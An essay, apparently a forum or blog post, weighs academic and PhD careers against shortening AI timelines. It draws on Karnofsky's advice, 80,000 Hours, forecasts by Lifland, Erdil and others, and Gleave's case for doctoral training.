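Such delays make it harder to keep other options open. 80,000 Hours suggests, as a very rough guide, leaving academia before your mid-thirties if you are going to leave. But in American biomedical research, the typical age for getting a first independent academic post had already risen to 38 by 2003. A biologist who waits for a clear answer about their academic prospects may therefore get it several years after the best time to leave.

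80,000 Hours therefore recommends setting exit conditions in advance, such as leaving after failing to get a postdoc in a top group within a couple of years of the PhD. It also advises people who already have a PhD and are unsure to lean towards staying, because academia is hard to re-enter. Both pieces of advice are reasonable, but the second can easily lead people to ignore their exit conditions, since almost everyone on a fixed-term contract is unsure. Karnofsky's test would be more useful with a deadline, because people can learn from it fairly early that they are doing badly but need much longer to learn that they are doing well enough.

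### 80,000 Hours on Karnofsky's framework

One commenter asked how far Karnofsky and 80,000 Hours disagreed. Someone from 80,000 Hours replied with what they called very quick reactions. They found the framework useful and agreed with the vast majority of what Karnofsky wrote about which talents to develop, but had trouble telling real disagreements from differences of emphasis. They also admitted that 80,000 Hours' own broad career categories were too abstract and that its priority paths often overshadowed them. They said they might adapt some of his more specific advice.

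The only difference they named was that Karnofsky seemed to put more weight on personal fit, other things being equal. This difference is small for academia, because the 80,000 Hours profile treats fit as more important in research than in most careers. Its reason is that the most successful researchers have far more impact than the rest.

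## The academic route as AI timelines shortened, 2023 to 2026

In 2023 Karnofsky published a list of the jobs he most wanted people to take to help the world through the arrival of advanced AI, and academia was not on it. The list included AI safety research and engineering, information security, other roles at AI companies, government and think tanks, political campaigns and forecasting. He mentioned established academic labs only in passing, as one place to do alignment research, alongside AI companies and independent non-profits. He told readers not to assume that this research required a particular degree or years of experience in a particular field.

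The 2023 list did not retract the 2021 post. The post covered aptitudes, while the list covered only jobs that bear on AI, so an epidemiologist or a moral philosopher would not have expected to find their work on it. Karnofsky also warned that the list would change a lot from year to year, and he still thought building skills outside AI was better than rushing into one of these jobs as a mediocre fit.

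But one of his worries counts against universities. He feared that good alignment research might eventually require the most advanced AI models, which would be extremely expensive and controlled only by the major companies. He hoped those companies would work with outside researchers but expected trouble over intellectual property.

### Karnofsky's move to Anthropic

Karnofsky himself joined one of those companies, Anthropic, in January 2025, according to Fortune (2025). He had been a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace after leaving Open Philanthropy, according to Harvard's short profile, *Holden Karnofsky*. At Anthropic he works largely on the Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the precautions the company intends to take as its models become more capable.

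In *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, an 80,000 Hours interview recorded in July 2025, Karnofsky said that around 2016 people who worried about AI could theorise about alignment, raise awareness or build a community, but they rarely found out whether any of it helped. By 2025 they could train a model to misbehave and test whether a remedy worked. He listed 39 projects he wanted people to take on, some of them in security or policy. He used to expect little from alignment research but now wanted to "shovel people into it". He also said that people can probably find a way to use whatever skills they have.

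This weakens two of his 2021 reasons for putting conventional success first. He had doubted that young people could tell which work would turn out to matter, but by 2025 he could name dozens of useful projects. He had also called the impact of someone's first years a rounding error compared with what they would do later, which is true only if the later period is long. In the 2025 interview he urged people not to assume that they should still be "climbing random ladders in the government". An academic career involves a similar climb and takes longer.

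Karnofsky has a conflict of interest when he advises people on where to work, because his wife, Daniela Amodei, is Anthropic's president and co-founder, and he has a large financial stake in the company. He raised the conflict himself, and said that he did not think everyone interested in AI safety should work there and that other organisations were doing amazing work. He still recommended choosing by personal fit when estimates of impact are too noisy to tell the options apart. This kept the main idea of the 2021 post, although he had become much less patient.

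### How long tenure takes and when AI might arrive

An American PhD usually takes five to seven years, a postdoc might take about three more, and tenure typically takes about six years after that. The table shows the dates for someone who started a PhD in 2021, when the post came out, and for someone who starts in 2027.

| PhD begins | PhD ends | Postdoc ends | Tenure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2026–28 | 2029–31 | 2035–37 |
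| 2027 | 2032–34 | 2035–37 | 2041–43 |

Economists and computer scientists often skip the postdoc, which would bring tenure forward by about three years.

In 2021 these dates were compatible with Karnofsky's own forecasts. In a series of essays he began that year, he discussed AI that could do essentially all the human work needed to advance science and technology. He thought such AI would more likely than not arrive this century, with a more than 10% chance that it would arrive by about 2036. The student who started in 2021 could expect tenure around then, and by his forecasts she would probably still have time to use it before such AI arrived.

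Forecasters' timelines were much shorter by November 2026, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) published *Q3.5 Timelines Update* for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. They mainly forecast when an AI company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. All of them thought this would probably happen in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed AI development substantially. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

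Lifland and colleagues' biggest piece of evidence came from METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that AI had caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues inferred that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast. Their simple extrapolations from this and other trends mostly put the arrival of the automated researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028.

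I would not plan a career around the exact year. METR's estimate covers one company, and METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3. Lifland and colleagues wrote quickly and said their modelling might contain mistakes, though they thought it very unlikely that any would overturn the conclusions. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up this large by November. That miss is a reason both to expect faster progress and to trust the model less.

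In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gave a later median of 2040 for full automation. Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the November forecast, disagree mainly about what happens once AI gets good at AI research. It might then use the same computers and data so much more efficiently that it speeds up its own improvement many times over. Erdil thought this 10–20% likely within three years, and Kokotajlo thought it more than 50% likely.

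This disagreement matters less than one might expect for someone deciding whether to aim for tenure. If full automation arrives at Erdil's median date, the student who started in 2021 will have had tenure for three to five years, and the one who starts in 2027 won't have it yet. Erdil gives about even odds to a later date, and governments and students may still want human experts after AI has overtaken them. But a plan that produces most of its benefits after tenure now requires either an unusually slow forecast or a good explanation of what professors will do once such AI exists.

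### What an academic can do before tenure

None of Karnofsky's five ways of helping strictly requires tenure. Doctoral students can do research from the start if their supervisors let them choose a useful topic. An adviser at 80,000 Hours cited two examples from AI safety, Alex Turner's thesis and a paper by Collin Burns, then a second-year PhD student. Students can also leave for a private lab whenever one will hire them, and in computer science most people leave the tenure track or never join it.

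The other three ways depend more on seniority. A student can help teach a class but usually needs an academic post to design one. Colleagues may take a student's paper seriously without changing their own plans. Governments mostly want advisers with some standing, although a PhD may be enough for a junior job. Tenure helps most with work like Roodman's, which can offend powerful people in the field.

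Even a tenured professor can lose the institute that makes her influential. Greaves's institute at Oxford closed four years after Karnofsky cited her as an example. Other philosophers and economists can still build on its papers, but a student who had hoped to join the institute after long training elsewhere would have been too late.

### Does fit matter more than timelines?

The same adviser at 80,000 Hours, writing in a personal capacity in January 2023, thought people worried too much about timelines when deciding on a PhD. The adviser believed that how well a particular PhD suits the person matters much more, and that people tend to misread forecasts by treating the median as the date when AI will arrive.

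The adviser illustrated this with Metaculus, a forecasting site. Its users gave a median of July 2027 for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people across a wide range of tasks. But they put only a 7% chance on 2027 and 41% on after January 2029, then six years away. They also gave a 9% chance that AI had already met the question's criteria. If it hadn't, and if all work becomes worthless once it does, starting a career six years later would preserve 41/91 of its value, or about 45%. The delay would be worthwhile if it made the person slightly more than twice as useful.

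Even this calculation is too harsh on PhDs. It assumes the student does nothing for six years, when a PhD is closer to a first research job. Work done after such AI arrives may also still have value. Some careers require the degree, so skipping it means choosing a different career, which may be better or worse for reasons unrelated to AI.

One commenter replied that this understated the urgency, because the calculation treats every year of work before advanced AI arrives as equally valuable. The commenter thought the AI safety community was probably growing by at least 40% a year, so people who helped build it early would have a larger effect. Research also has steps that must happen in order, so a hundred people working for one year won't achieve nearly as much as ten people working for ten. The commenter estimated that an extra year of work now could be worth three to ten times as much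 as one ten years from now.

The commenter added that people can do more good if AI arrives soon, so they should prepare for that case more than its probability alone suggests. Someone who gives equal chances to short, medium and long timelines might want the community to put 70% of its effort into the short ones. The commenter accepted that moving a median forecast from 25 years to 20 hardly matters compared with the probability that AI arrives in less than ten.

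The adviser agreed that these effects belonged in the calculation but thought others favored doing a PhD. Someone who does a PhD mainly gives up the most junior years of their working life. People who work shortly before advanced AI arrives will know better what it looks like, and experienced researchers become more useful as the field fills with junior people who need direction. It is also easier to drop out of a PhD than to get into one at short notice.

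The November 2026 forecasts change the numbers considerably. If the chance that AI beats experts at nearly everything before 2028 is 35–65%, then on the adviser's simple model a six-year delay preserves at most 35–65% of a career's value. To make up for that, the PhD would have to make someone at least 1.5 to 3 times as useful, and probably more, since AI could also arrive between 2028 and 2033. With Erdil's median of 2040, doubling someone's usefulness would be more than enough. An excellent PhD might double a future researcher's usefulness compared with starting untrained, but it is much less likely to do so compared with six years in a good research job, which is the alternative for many applicants in AI.

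### Does a PhD train better researchers?

The best case for a PhD comes from Adam Gleave, who did one at Berkeley with Stuart Russell and later co-founded FAR.AI, an AI safety non-profit. Gleave, Ortega and McGowan argue that AI safety is short of "research leads", people who can think of new lines of research, judge which are promising and supervise others on them. Testing an idea can take six months. A good supervisor can often tell in one meeting that it will fail, and explain why, so a student who proposes an idea every week learns much faster than someone working alone. Engineers at AI companies usually carry out other people's ideas, so they get less practice at thinking of and judging their own. Independent researchers can choose their own ideas but often have no mentor.

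Gleave did not think most people in AI safety needed a PhD, and thought that someone who wants to be a very strong engineer would learn faster on a good team. He also warned that a PhD teaches people how to get research ideas to work but little about whether the results matter for safety. Students have to learn that elsewhere, for example through internships or workshops.

A commenter objected that many PhDs teach bad methods, reward obscure writing and sometimes encourage fraud. The commenter thought almost any other job would be better preparation than a PhD without a supervisor who does honest, clear work. Gleave agreed that students should look for such a supervisor and question the supervisor's current students before accepting an offer. But he thought even a mediocre PhD teaches useful habits, like comparing a result with a baseline, repeating an experiment with different random seeds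 and reporting confidence intervals. He often found these habits missing from the work of AI safety researchers who had neither done a PhD nor had close supervision. He had seen people with poor supervisors become fine researchers, though he acknowledged that universities may have admitted people who would have done well anyway.

I find this persuasive as an account of how people learn research, but it depends on timelines more than the argument about fit does. Gleave and colleagues say that becoming a research lead takes around five years and looks unattractive to anyone who expects transformative AI within that time. If transformative AI were ten years away, someone would have about five years left to use the training. A student starting in 2027 would have a reasonable case for the training if Erdil's median is right, but hardly any if Lifland and colleagues are right.

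Gleave most wants students to learn to judge which research ideas are worth pursuing, but AI may be learning this skill too, a problem he did not discuss. Lifland and colleagues call the skill "research taste" and use it to forecast when AI will replace human researchers. When they adjusted their model to fit METR's estimate, it typically put AI's research taste in September 2026 level with that of a median researcher. This result is inferred from a model rather than measured, but a student who spends five years acquiring good judgment has reason to consider how long it will stay scarce.

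### Applying, leaving and staying out

*You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)*, written in autumn 2024 for people starting out in AI safety, recommends that those without better plans apply first and decide later. An application takes a few days to a few weeks, and fees are around $80 per university. Most American deadlines fall in or around December for a start the following autumn, so someone who doesn't apply has to wait another year. A PhD also offers steadier funding than short research grants, with similar freedom. Students who find something better can leave, though this may upset their supervisor and make supervisors warier of future applicants interested in safety.

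This is good advice whether timelines are short or long, because it takes little effort and doesn't commit the applicant to anything. Its weakness is that people often stay even when they could leave.

Someone who had started and quit a PhD in AI safety in Germany argued on the Effective Altruism Forum that many students stay because quitting feels like failure, and that many more should quit. Before starting, they had promised themselves to reconsider partway through. When the time came, they were unhappy and unproductive and no longer believed their work had much impact, so they left and were glad they did.

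Their other complaints were mostly about distance from the companies that build AI. Academics can spend a year on a paper that nobody at those companies uses. They often don't know which safety problems the companies are facing, and may work for years on one they have persuaded themselves is important. They also lack the computing power for some experiments and have little or no access to the inner workings of the most advanced models. A reader who asked how serious the shortage of computing power was was told it was a medium-sized problem. An academic can often show that an idea works on a small model, but then needs someone at a company to like it enough to try it on a large one. Studying how models work internally, attacking them to expose weaknesses and designing tests for them all take less computing power than training a leading model.

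The former student also thought AI employers cared little about degrees, and mentioned that the leaders of the interpretability teams at Google and Anthropic, which study how models work internally, had no graduate degree. We can't infer much about the typical applicant from two successful people, and Gleave's impression was that most research leads in industry do have PhDs. Both views can be right if companies hire for research ability and most people still acquire it at university. Karnofsky's 2021 post described people moving to private labs before finishing a PhD, and the former student's account suggests that some can do so without starting one.

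But the former student was describing their own experience of one country's system, and conceded that a PhD can still be the best option. Jobs in AI safety are so competitive that a decent PhD programme may be easier to get into, and a visa for several years of study can matter more than any argument about training. The degree can also help in AI policy. A commenter who disagreed with the post thought that people who want to do research should do a PhD if they can get a place, because it is the easiest research funding to get without already having a PhD. The commenter suggested that these people first work in an ordinary job for a while, to find out whether they want to do research or just don't want to leave university.
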